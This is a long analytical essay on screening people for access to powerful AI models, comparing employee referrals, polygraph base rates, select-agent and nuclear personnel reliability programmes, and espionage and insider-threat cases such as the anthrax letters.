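The nearest equivalent to vouching in the labour market is the employee referral, in which an employee recommends a friend, relative or former colleague for a job. Burks, Cowgill and colleagues (2015), in *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals*, examined personnel data from nine large call-centre, trucking and high-technology firms. Referred and other applicants had similar skills on paper, and on most measures the referred workers were about as productive as their colleagues. But the referred truck drivers had fewer accidents, and the referred high-tech workers produced more patents.

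The accident rates are the most relevant to AI access because they measure care. Referred drivers looked no better on paper but crashed less often, so the people who recommended them may have known something that wasn't on the application, such as that a cousin never drives when tired. But a driver who got the job through a friend may also take extra care to avoid embarrassing that friend. In AI access, this motive would help a developer only as long as the user valued the friendship and expected the friend to hear of any misuse.

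Evidence that referred workers do the job better is weaker than evidence that they stay longer. *The value of hiring through employee referrals in developed countries* (Hoffman, 2017) lists lower turnover and lower recruiting costs among the benefits for firms, but describes higher productivity only as possible. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) introduced referral programmes at random in a grocery chain and found that they reduced the rate at which staff left by 15 per cent. Referred workers stayed longer than others, but most of the reduction came from workers without a referral. They stayed longer in shops that had a programme, apparently because staff liked having a say in hiring, so most of the reduction did not depend on how well staff judged their friends.

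Larger bonuses in the same experiment brought in more referrals, but of lower quality. This complicates Dixit's argument that an intermediary must earn enough to have something to lose. If a developer paid referees for each applicant they recommended, the referees would have a reason to recommend people they barely knew. To avoid this, the developer would have to make the payment depend on how those people behaved later.

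People also tend to recommend others like themselves. In *Do Informal Referrals Lead to Better Matches*, Brown, Setren and Topa (2012) studied one American corporation that recorded which workers current employees had referred. Most referrals were between people of similar age, gender, ethnicity, education and seniority in the same part of the company. Referred support staff stayed much longer than other support staff, but this difference was smaller at higher levels of the company. If referrals to AI developers followed the same pattern, they would reveal least about senior specialists, the people most likely to ask for advanced access.

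A bias of this kind may weaken as an organization grows. In *The Dynamics of Referral Hiring and Racial Inequality*, Miller and Schmutte used data from Brazil and found that firms were more likely to hire people of the founder's race and less likely to dismiss them afterwards. Both differences shrank as a firm hired more people. The dismissal rate may have been lower because founders and early staff knew more about the people in their own circles, though favouritism could also explain it. Miller and Schmutte attribute the change over time to employees who are hired without a referral and then recommend people from circles the founder never knew. A trust network that admits only people its members recommend has no such newcomers. A developer could add them by approving some applicants through an open procedure and letting them vouch for others.

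A referral may be especially valuable to people outside the dominant group who get one. *Black Employees Are More Likely to Be Promoted When They Were Referred* examined nearly 16,000 people whom a large American sales company hired between 2003 and 2013, more than a third of them through referrals. Black employees had a better chance of promotion if they had been referred. The unfairness then lies mostly in who gets a referral, which was Marten's difficulty until her supervisor changed jobs.

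### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Employers can accept methods that are right 64 per cent of the time because good and bad workers are both common. Screening for spies is much harder because spies are rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether the US Department of Energy should use polygraphs to screen staff at its laboratories. The examiner asks questions while a polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signs, then infers from the recordings whether the person is lying.

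In its report, the Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, all tested with a polygraph whose accuracy index is 0.90. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen spy looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee, so guessing would score 0.50. The Council considered 0.90 better than anyone could expect of a polygraph in practice. Even at that accuracy, an agency can still choose how suspicious the recordings must look before someone fails.

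| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies caught | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees wrongly flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of flagged people who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Among 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, the strict threshold flags eight spies (80 per cent) and about 1,600 loyal employees (16 per cent). Someone who fails the test therefore has only about a one in 200 chance of being a spy. The lenient threshold clears almost all the loyal employees, but also eight of the ten spies.

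The share of flagged people who actually have a trait depends mainly on the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that has it. When the National Research Council applied the same imaginary test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 per cent of those who failed were guilty. At a given threshold, the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty person caught is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when half are. Improving the test's accuracy or changing the threshold makes much less difference. The Council added that the same would be true of any method with similar accuracy, which would include interviews, background checks and friends' opinions.

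The base rate could be even lower for AI access. If two of 10,000 applicants would misuse a model, the strict test would wrongly flag about 1,600 honest people and catch, on average, 1.6 of the two. The Department of Energy could hardly treat 1,600 of its staff as suspected spies, but a developer can give flagged applicants the ordinary version of the model and ask them for more evidence. A second check would help a great deal if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In the Council's example, a second test of the same quality, applied only to the 1,606 people who failed, would wrongly flag about 256 loyal employees instead of 1,598 and still catch six of the ten spies. The Council thought such sequences of tests should work in theory but found no serious research on them. In practice, two checks on an AI researcher may well rely on the same publications and referees, and so make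 the same mistakes.

The table is an illustration, and the evidence about real polygraphs is poor. The Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes. It found only one field study of pre-employment screening, and that study was flawed. Supporters of the main polygraph technique have since argued that it is at least 90 per cent accurate. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Ben-Shakhar and Iacono, 2019) reviewed the later research and concluded that its quality had hardly improved and that the Council's main findings still held. The arithmetic of base rates is the same whichever side is right.

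### The chance of at least one wrong grant

Screening lowers the risk from each user, but the total risk still grows with the number of users. Let q be the probability that an approved user would misuse the model and n the number of approved users. The probability that all n are harmless is (1 − q)^n, so the probability that at least one would misuse the model is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 2 in 10,000 approved users would misuse their access, q is 0.0002. The chance of at least one wrong grant is then about 2 per cent among 100 users, 18 per cent among 1,000, 50 per cent among 3,500 and 86 per cent among 10,000. A developer with 10,000 users would have to improve its selection until only 2 in a million approved users would misuse their access to bring that chance down to 2 per cent.

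No hiring method comes close to that. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom two, on average, would misuse access. If the developer approves everyone, there is an 86 per cent chance that it approves at least one person who would misuse access. Refusing everyone who failed the Council's hypothetical strict test would lower that chance to 33 per cent, but about 1,600 honest people would lose access. With the lenient threshold, the developer would refuse only about 40 people, but the chance would still be 80 per cent. A developer with thousands of users therefore has to plan for approving some people who will misuse access, whichever selection method it uses.

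The formula assumes that users are independent, so that knowing one user's intentions doesn't help predict another's. Vouching can break this assumption, because people who plan a crime may recommend their partners. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 10,000 users belong to 1,000 circles of ten, and the members of each circle are either all harmless or all dangerous. If each circle has a 2 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous users is still two, but the chance of having any is 18 per cent, compared with 86 per cent if users were independent. However, if there are any dangerous users, there are at least ten, each with nine friends who will vouch for them.

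The formula also holds q constant as the group grows, which understates the larger group's risk if early users are safer. Suppose the staff know the first 100 users well and 2 in 10,000 of such users would misuse access, compared with 4 in 10,000 for the next 9,900. The chance of at least one wrong grant is then 98 per cent, instead of the 86 per cent given by a constant q of 2 in 10,000. But q could also fall as a programme gains experience and improves its procedures. Nobody has measured q for any group of AI users, so whether it rises or falls is guesswork.

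### Why misuse is harder to study than job performance

An employer learns within a year or so whether a new worker is good at the job, and researchers can compare many good workers with many bad ones. If 2 in 10,000 people would misuse a model, the 7,864 people in the studies of structured interviews would include one or two of them, too few to show which interview answers predict misuse. Referral studies can't show who would misuse a model either, because they count resignations, accidents and patents. A good driver's friends may know that the driver is careful, but someone who plans to steal a model has strong reason to hide the plan from friends too.

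Concealment also makes the records incomplete. A supervisor can see slow work, but undetected misuse goes into the records as a success. Refusals leave almost no evidence of their effect. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, for example, can count the people they turn away but not the harm they prevented.

A small network can easily have a clean record even if its members judge applicants badly. If 2 in 10,000 of the people they chose would misuse access, a network of 100 would have no misuse 98 per cent of the time. If the rate were ten times higher, it would still have none 82 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was no higher than 2 in 10,000, a developer would need about 15,000 users with no misuse, and would have to be sure of detecting every case. If it detected only half of them, it would need about 30,000 users.

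Attackers also adapt to the test. Job applicants rehearse for interviews, but few spend years building a false career to get one job. The National Research Council warned that people can deliberately change every bodily sign a polygraph measures, and that those who pose major security threats have the strongest incentive and the most resources to learn how. A foreign intelligence service could likewise prepare an agent for a structured interview about software flaws. Winning a referee's trust takes more time and resources, which is an advantage of personal knowledge. But if an agent succeeds, the developer receives a sincere recommendation from someone it trusts and has less reason to keep checking.

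## Records from biological and nuclear reliability programmes

The United States screens the people who handle its deadliest pathogens and its nuclear weapons, and both programmes have records going back many years. These records are more relevant to an AI developer than hiring studies are, because they cover work in which, as with powerful AI models, one person with access could do enormous harm. They show how many people the authorities refused or removed, and on what grounds, but they are much less clear about whether any of those people were dangerous.

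### How a scientist gets access to anthrax

Select agents are pathogens and toxins whose possession and use American law restricts, such as the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and the poison ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules. According to the programme's annual report for 2024, the laboratory must first register by describing its rooms, the agents it wants, the planned work and the people who will do it. Inspectors visit before it gets a certificate. This can take years. Of two applications from 2019, the programme approved one in 2024 and the applicant withdrew the other.

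The laboratory decides which of its people need access. According to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), the federal check comes only after a laboratory has chosen someone for other reasons, such as their training.

The candidate then hands over fingerprints and answers questions about crimes, drugs, mental health and immigration status. An FBI unit searches government databases for anything that disqualifies the person by law. The grounds appear in the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by a panel that advises the US government. The law bars anyone who:

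- is a fugitive, or faces a charge or has a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- uses illegal drugs
- is in the country unlawfully, or comes from a state that sponsors terrorism and has no permanent US residence
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces
- has a formal finding of mental incapacity against them, or a committal to a mental institution
- is under reasonable suspicion of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent group, or of working for a foreign power.

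Approval now lasts three years, down from five in 2009. The FBI gets an automatic notice if police arrest and fingerprint an approved person, and by 2009 it had also begun to recheck all approved people against its databases about every six months. The laboratory can withdraw access at any time, and anyone the programme refuses can appeal.

This procedure meets all four tests of institutional vetting. It also divides the work between local monitors and a centre, much as Dixit's two-tier model does. If Ilse Marten studied anthrax instead of software, her college would judge her competence and her need for access, and the FBI would check only whether she belonged to a forbidden category. Her lack of famous colleagues wouldn't matter, but she would have to work in a registered laboratory.

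The FBI check is only a search of electronic records. The National Research Council explained that it doesn't affect people with depression or bipolar disorder, or people who have voluntarily had psychiatric treatment, even in hospital. A personnel reliability programme goes much further and may include interviews with people who know the candidate, a review of complete medical records, psychological tests, drug tests, credit checks and a polygraph. It continues for as long as the person has access, with repeated examinations and a duty to report problems in oneself and in colleagues.

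The nuclear weapons programme is the main American example. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes two levels of post: "controlled", which requires a Secret clearance, and "critical", which requires a Top Secret clearance. Everyone selected must take drug tests, and people in certain command and control posts also face random polygraph examinations.

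### Eighteen refusals

The select agent programme's report for 2024 contains these figures:

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| People with current approval at the end of the year | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted during the year | 4,210 |
| People refused | 18 |
| Appeals against refusal | 4 |
| Successful appeals | 0 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

The report doesn't give the number of people who applied in 2024, which is needed to calculate a refusal rate. Dividing 18 by 8,902 gives 0.2 per cent, but that isn't the share of applicants refused, because the 8,902 are people who held approval on the last day of the year. Many of them applied in 2022 or 2023, and none of the 18 is among them.

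The closest substitute is the number of decisions, 4,210 approvals plus 18 refusals, which gives a refusal rate of 0.43 per cent. The approvals include renewals, and they count a scientist twice if two laboratories requested access for the same person. The rate for newcomers could be considerably higher. If newcomers received only 1,400 of the approvals and all 18 refusals, the programme refused 1.3 per cent of them. A summary of 2025 data that the Federal Select Agent Program (2026) published in June 2026 doesn't help, because it covers how quickly the programme issued inspection reports.

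The National Research Council reported in 2009 that 192 of 31,349 applications had been rejected, or 0.61 per cent. Fifty-eight people had appealed and 22 had won. At that time an appeal could only correct factual errors, so at least one rejection in nine rested on a mistake of fact. This is one of the few counts of wrong refusals, though it covers only those that the applicant could prove. None of the four appeals in 2024 succeeded, but four are too few to show that the records have become more accurate.

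The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity took the low rejection rate as a sign that laboratories were already weeding out unsuitable people, or that the prospect of an FBI check kept them from applying. The National Research Council thought the rate could equally mean that the check was too lenient, and concluded that nobody could tell without knowing how many dangerous people had applied. The Council's view is safer, since a check that missed every dangerous applicant could produce the same rate.

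Of the 18 people the programme refused in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. None was refused for suspected terrorism or work for a foreign power, although the law was written largely with those threats in mind.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Twenty-two people became infected and five died. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for decades at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

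Part of that evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters included several rare variants, and the FBI looked for four of them in more than 1,000 samples from laboratories. It found all four together in only eight samples, and traced all eight to one flask in Ivins's care. A National Research Council committee reviewed this work in *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011). It found the results consistent with the flask being the source, but not proof of it, partly because the same variants could have arisen separately in another culture. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from, and it did not judge whether Ivins was guilty. The Justice Department also relied on other evidence, such as the hours Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly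 before the mailings. Several of his former colleagues never accepted that he did it.

Ivins's state of mind is less disputed. *The Amerithrax Case* (2011), a report by a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists whom a federal judge allowed to read his medical records, describes a long history of mental illness. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman, and he had written to a colleague about his own paranoid thoughts. The panel concluded that the Army could have found disqualifying information in his records if anyone had looked. In 2002 his supervisors learned that months earlier he had cleaned up anthrax spores outside the containment area without telling them. He kept his access for years afterwards. People at Fort Detrick trusted him enough that he had helped the FBI examine powder from one of the letters.

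The Ivins case reflects poorly on both personal trust and institutional vetting. His colleagues had known him for many years, as long as could be expected in any personal trust network. The FBI began checking for legal disqualifications only after the attacks, but Ivins would probably have passed such a check in 2001, since he was an American with no serious conviction and had sought treatment voluntarily. A reliability programme with a proper medical review would have been much more likely to remove him.

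The Ivins case shows that alarming information can exist for years, known to a counsellor and a few colleagues, without reaching anyone who decides about access. It doesn't show that medical reviews are good at finding attackers, because the panel started from one man whom the FBI had already named and worked backwards through his records. The panel could not say how many other scientists had equally worrying records and never hurt anyone. If those who doubt Ivins's guilt are right, a medical review would have removed a troubled scientist and left the real sender in place.

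### Wider screening or a better laboratory culture

After 2001 the Army introduced a programme of "biological surety" for its laboratories. Surety comes from the nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it combines physical security, safety, accurate inventories and personnel reliability. Scientists who wanted access to dangerous pathogens had to undergo the same kind of medical review and continued observation as missile crews. The argument for this is easy to see after the anthrax letters of 2001. The Army's laboratories also had the medical staff and security offices to carry it out, and many of their employees were used to strict rules.

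The FBI's conclusion about Ivins raised the question of whether every laboratory in the country, including those at universities, should do the same. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against it in 2009. The board listed qualities it wanted in people with access, such as emotional stability, sound judgement and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, but found no objective way to measure several of them. A credit check, for instance, would flag graduate students with large loans, and the board could think of no sensible rule for judging reliability from debt. It also found little evidence that any of the additional checks could identify someone who intended harm.

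The board also expected a national programme to do damage. It might drive talented young scientists from the research that produces vaccines into other subjects, or drive the research abroad. It might isolate those who stayed from other scientists, which could make an insider attack more likely. It would also protect less than a nuclear programme does, because most select agents also occur in nature, where a terrorist could collect them.

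Later figures don't show whether the rules drove people away. The number of registered laboratories has mostly fallen since 2015, and 105 withdrew between then and the end of 2024. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. That may be the only reason, but a laboratory that dropped the research because the rules were too much trouble could truthfully say the same.

The board recommended a stronger FBI check and a "culture of responsibility" instead of a national programme. In such a culture, laboratory heads know their staff well and people report worrying behaviour. The board also wanted laboratories to speak to previous employers in person rather than rely only on letters of reference, which is a more careful way of using vouching. The board followed up in 2011 with practical guidance on hiring, reporting and leadership.

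The board applied its standard of evidence inconsistently. It rejected medical and psychological checks because nobody had shown that they identify insider threats, but it had no better evidence for laboratory culture. It relied on recommendations for engaged leadership from many of the people it consulted, some of whom would have been subject to the checks. Investigators had also not briefed the board on the personnel side of the anthrax case, so it advised on the insider threat without an official account of what people around Ivins had known.

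The National Research Council reached similar conclusions in 2009 but gave a firmer reason for relying on colleagues. It cited research on espionage, workplace violence and terrorism which found that people rarely attack on impulse. Most move gradually from an idea to an act and give signs along the way, which their colleagues are best placed to notice. Untrained colleagues are likely to miss these signs, so the Council recommended training. It favoured keeping the FBI check but proposed that appeals consider the circumstances of an old offence as well as errors in the record. It was open to drug tests for people who handle the most dangerous agents. It also warned that screening can make an organization complacent. For example, an employer that introduces an honesty test and then turns off its cameras may suffer more theft than before.

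It is hard to get people to report their colleagues. The Council described a scheme for American airline pilots in which trained volunteers from the pilots' union talk to a pilot whom others think unfit to fly because of stress or a personal conflict. The volunteers are independent of management, keep everything confidential and write nothing down. The scheme relies on trust between colleagues, and pilots are willing to use it partly because it keeps no records, though this would be a fault in institutional vetting. The Council doubted that people would be as open about security concerns as about safety. A scientist who says that a friend might be a terrorist may end the friend's career, whereas saying that the friend is exhausted may get the friend some rest.

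In 2012 the government settled on a compromise. It created a category, Tier 1, for the agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess people's suitability before giving them access and keep observing them afterwards, but each laboratory designs its own procedure. By the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered laboratories and other organizations held Tier 1 agents.

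Another precaution, the two-person rule, depends less on judging character. Nobody may be alone with the dangerous material, and each of the two people must know enough to notice if the other does something forbidden. The best argument for the rule is that Ivins spent nights alone in the laboratory. If one scientist in 1,000 were willing to steal a pathogen and supervisors paired people at random, only one pair in a million would consist of two willing thieves. Such pairs would be much more likely if friends chose each other as partners.

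The main arguments against the two-person rule in biology are practical. A laboratory would need a second qualified person for every after-hours check on an experiment, and in a high-containment room that person would also be at risk of infection. The second person may also miss a theft, because a thief needs only a trace of a living organism and can grow more elsewhere. AI developers could apply the rule where few people need access and the act is easy to recognize, as when an employee copies a model's weights out of a secure system. The rule would not work for an outside researcher who uses a helpful-only model from home.

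### Removals from the nuclear force

The Defense Department began its reliability programme for nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, and it has counted the people it removes. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the figures for 1975 to 1990. Some of them are as follows:

| Year | People in the programme | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
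| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the 16 years, the military removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of removals, unsuitable mental, physical or character traits for 20 per cent, criminal or similar conduct for 16 per cent and poor attitude for 15 per cent. Alcohol and negligence made up the rest. The removal rate fell sharply in the mid-1980s, which Abrams attributed mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military had introduced in 1981. In surveys, the share of personnel who had used drugs in the past month dropped from 27 per cent in 1980 to about 14 per cent in 1985.

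All of these people had passed the initial screening. Some had hidden a problem, but many must have developed one later, as people do over years in a stressful job. This is the best evidence in either field that approvals become less reliable over time and that approved people need continued checks. But an AI developer would have no reason to expect the same rate among its users as in a force of mostly young servicemen.

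The figures don't support Abrams's more alarming conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear force at any one time. The 1,900 were removed over a year, some of them for a poor attitude. If the military took six months on average to notice a problem, about 950 people with problems it would later notice were in the force on a typical day. Nobody knows how many others had problems it never noticed.

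Removal counts can also mislead when they are given without the reasons for removal. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) covers a similar programme at the Department of Energy from 1992 to 2000. In most years, fewer than 5 per cent of removals were related to a person's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most people left the programme because they retired, their paperwork was late or their post no longer required it.

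When the nuclear programme missed a problem, the cause was usually poor communication. At the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held certification, an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower in January 1989. For weeks he had talked of suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Over the next year, two other certified men with ties to the base killed four people, and then a missile technician from the base killed three people and himself. None of these men misused a nuclear weapon, and the technicians among them could have helped to launch one only by working with others.

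According to *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Marine's fellow servicemen had not reported his talk of suicide because he was always "joking around". The technician's colleagues knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and said he would have no problem killing anyone. None of this reached the officers who ran the programme. A senior official told GAO that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to a problem, and the rules at the time did not require such reports.

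The men's friends knew what formal screening had missed and kept it to themselves, which is a reason to doubt that a personal trust network would police itself. Some may have stayed silent out of loyalty, and others may have got used to the behaviour. People who vouch for one another's access to an AI model would have the same reasons to stay silent, and they might also be embarrassed to have recommended the person.

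Although the programme had written rules, medical checks and tens of thousands of members, GAO also found that it still depended in some respects on local officers' judgement. At one of the four sites GAO visited, six of the 54 people whose files it examined had used drugs before joining, including one who admitted to using marijuana 20 to 30 times. The certifying officers had accepted all six. Their decisions may have been reasonable, but the files did not explain them. The services also had different rules for repeating background investigations. The Army repeated them every five years for everyone in critical posts, the Air Force did so only for military staff in those posts, and the Navy had no such requirement.

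Strict reliability rules take up staff time and can encourage people to hide their problems. For a time, the Air Force automatically suspended people before a medical appointment, until a doctor and the programme cleared them. This took healthy people off duty and gave anyone who disliked being suspended a reason to put off seeing a doctor. A Department of Defense (2014) review listed the reliability programme among the personnel problems of the nuclear force, and Barksdale Air Force Base's *DoD, Air Force nuclear force reviews consistent with force improvement efforts* describes how the Air Force then ended automatic suspension and cut the paperwork. GAO later found that the services had made the recommended changes. These sources show that the rules were a burden, but they don't count the working days lost or the people who avoided a doctor. The clearest evidence of concealment is still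 the Bangor cases, in which the people who kept quiet were colleagues.

### What a year without thefts proves

The select agent programme recorded no thefts in 2024. It received nine reports of losses, meaning material that a laboratory could not account for. One laboratory found the missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to poor records, as when someone destroys a sample and forgets to update the inventory. There were also 273 releases, most of which exposed workers to an agent, for example through a spill or a needle. Laboratories provided health checks or treatment to 945 people, and nobody fell ill. Unregistered laboratories, many of which discover a select agent only when they test a patient's sample, accounted for 876 of these people. Because releases are accidents, they provide almost no evidence about whether the programme approved the right people.

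The absence of thefts is some reassurance, because if approved scientists were stealing pathogens in large numbers, some would probably get caught. But a single year without thefts rules out little, since even if thefts averaged three a year, about one year in 20 would have none.

Even a longer record would provide little evidence about screening in particular. Suppose that one theft would occur every 20 years on average without screening, and that screening would halve this rate. The chance of 20 years without a theft would then be 37 per cent without screening and 61 per cent with it. Twenty years without a theft would therefore be only weak evidence that screening worked, and the locks, inventories and inspections introduced at about the same time could equally explain the result.

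Some thefts would also leave no trace, because a scientist can take a speck from a culture and leave the vial in its place and the inventory correct. If the FBI was right about Ivins, he used spores from a flask he was responsible for, and preparing them would have looked much like his ordinary work. Copying a model's weights similarly leaves the original in place.

Better evidence would have to come from comparing laboratories with and without reliability programmes. In 2009, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity suggested that institutions which set up their own programmes should monitor the costs and effects. Thefts are too rare to compare, but colleagues become worried often enough that researchers could compare how often their concerns reach a supervisor and how often the supervisor acts on them.

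## What insider cases show

The biological and nuclear programmes removed many people whom they judged unreliable, but hardly any who had betrayed anyone. Court cases provide evidence about people who did. Since 1947 the United States has caught about 200 of its citizens passing secrets or trying to, and researchers have used the public record of each case to study who had approved these people, when they became disloyal and whether anyone noticed. Most held an official security clearance, but this is weaker evidence against vetting than it seems, because few people can get access to military secrets without one.

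### Why organizations miss insiders

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected security failures from armies, banks and bodyguards to warn managers of nuclear sites. They argue that managers trust background checks too much. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a nuclear plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, when he stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium in 1992. Bunn and Sagan count him among the insiders who turned to crime only after they were hired, so a background check at hiring would have found nothing.

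Managers also tend to believe their own colleagues are safe, even if they can imagine traitors elsewhere. In June 1984 the Indian government sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, received death threats afterwards, and her security staff prepared for an attack from outside. Some officials wanted to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of the compound. She refused because she felt she could hardly call herself secular if she removed members of one community from her house. On 31 October two Sikh guards killed her. One had joined recently, but the other, Beant Singh, had guarded her for years and was her favourite.

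Gandhi had a respectable reason to refuse, since the proposal would have penalized loyal guards for their religion. But her long acquaintance with Beant Singh was evidence only of what he had been like before June 1984, and she kept relying on it after an event that might have changed his loyalties.

Institutions can miss even glaring warning signs if nobody puts them together. Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009. For years he had told colleagues and supervisors that he thought suicide bombing was justified, and the FBI had seen his emails to a foreign terrorist. The Army kept detailed notes on him at each post but destroyed them whenever he moved, as it did for all officers. The evaluation reports that went with him were all positive. When investigators in Washington looked into the emails, they read only those reports and spoke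 to none of his colleagues. Officers at his old hospital had little reason to start the slow process of removing him, because he was about to transfer. Bunn and Sagan cite the military phrase "packaged for export", which describes giving a poor performer good marks so that another command will take him. A university that wanted to get rid of a difficult researcher could similarly write a warm reference to an AI company.

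Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders, which found that 97 per cent of the saboteurs had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. The figure leaves out everybody who caused similar worry but did no harm, so it doesn't show how useful such worries are as warnings. Where sabotage is rare, those people would probably far outnumber the saboteurs, as loyal employees outnumbered spies in the polygraph example.

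Some insiders are honest people under threat. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers were needed to open the vault, so the thieves held both their families hostage. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part, but a court acquitted him. The two-person rule didn't stop the robbery, and neither a background check nor a friend's recommendation would have helped.

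### Who the spies were

The US Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986, after the FBI caught a Navy radioman who had been selling secrets for about 20 years. The centre keeps a database of espionage offenders, built mainly from open sources such as press reports and books. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 American citizens from this database. Most were convicted spies, but Herbig also included people who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if there was clear evidence against them.

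*The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), another PERSEREC study, covers a narrower group. Its 83 offenders all took material from the Defense Department, were arrested after November 1985, and were found guilty or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case separately, and a third settled any remaining disagreement. Some offenders appear in both studies, so the totals can't simply be added.

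| When the offence began | Herbig | Jaros and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance | 138 | 53 |
| Held no clearance | 62 | 17 |
| Unknown | 9 | 13 |
| Total | 209 | 83 |

Leaving out the unknowns, 69 per cent of Herbig's offenders and 76 per cent of the other group held a clearance when they began.

The cases of the 62 people without a security clearance are a good guide to how people pass on what they have access to. Twenty-two of them worked with someone who had access or who remembered secrets from an earlier job. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, spent decades transcribing the notes that her husband brought home from the State Department and helping him pass them to Cuba. Another 12 once had access themselves and used what they remembered or had kept. An AI developer that closes a former user's account likewise can't take back what that person has learned or copied.

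Friends and relatives also bring people into espionage, so even a friend who knows an applicant well and vouches for them may be a reason to refuse access. Of the 27 recruits in Herbig's study who began spying after 1989, 11 were drawn in by a friend or relative and 16 by a foreign intelligence service. In an earlier case, American prosecutors say that Marta Velazquez befriended Ana Montes, a fellow graduate student, in 1984 and recruited her to spy for Cuba. Montes rose to be the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency before pleading guilty in 2002. Velazquez had not stood trial when Herbig wrote.

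### Bad from the start, or changed later

Every clearance held by an offender counts as a wrong grant. A better check might have stopped those who already meant to misuse their access when they were approved. For those who changed afterwards, the approval was also out of date, and only a later check could have helped.

Jaros and colleagues found that nine of the 83 offenders had sought a particular job in order to take material. The category could include someone who turned down a promotion to keep their access, so a few of the nine may have been honest when first hired. The study found no evidence of such a plan for the other 74 (89 per cent). In *Espionage*, Fischer describes a separate government project in which psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed 30 convicted spies. None of the 30 had taken a position of trust intending to spy.

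Both findings probably understate how many meant harm from the start. Public records rarely show what someone intended when they applied for a job, and a prisoner has reason to describe himself as a decent employee who went wrong. But the two findings agree, and Jaros and colleagues found events that could have changed people. A setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decision of 20 of the 83, and trouble in a marriage or relationship contributed for eight. Money was the most common motive, though few seem to have been in financial difficulty.

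The one-in-nine figure may understate the share of would-be attackers who apply with bad intentions, because most of these people had already passed a check. Suppose that 100 people apply for clearances in order to spy and the check stops 90 of them, while 80 honest applicants get through and turn to spying later. Only ten of the 90 spies inside, or 11 per cent, meant to spy from the start, even though the applicants who meant to spy outnumbered those who turned to it later. An AI developer with a weaker check would let in a larger share of the applicants with bad intentions. Applying for a research account also takes only an afternoon, whereas a spy who wants military secrets may have to spend years in a job.

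The espionage cases give a developer strong reason to recheck approved users, but little reason to relax the first check. If Ilse Marten passed an excellent review in January, but her college dismissed her in June and a rival company offered to pay for her results, the developer could learn little about her in December from that review.

### The airman whose colleagues knew

In April 2023, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for sharing top-secret documents with an online group. Some of the documents were about the war in Ukraine. He pleaded guilty in March 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence that November.

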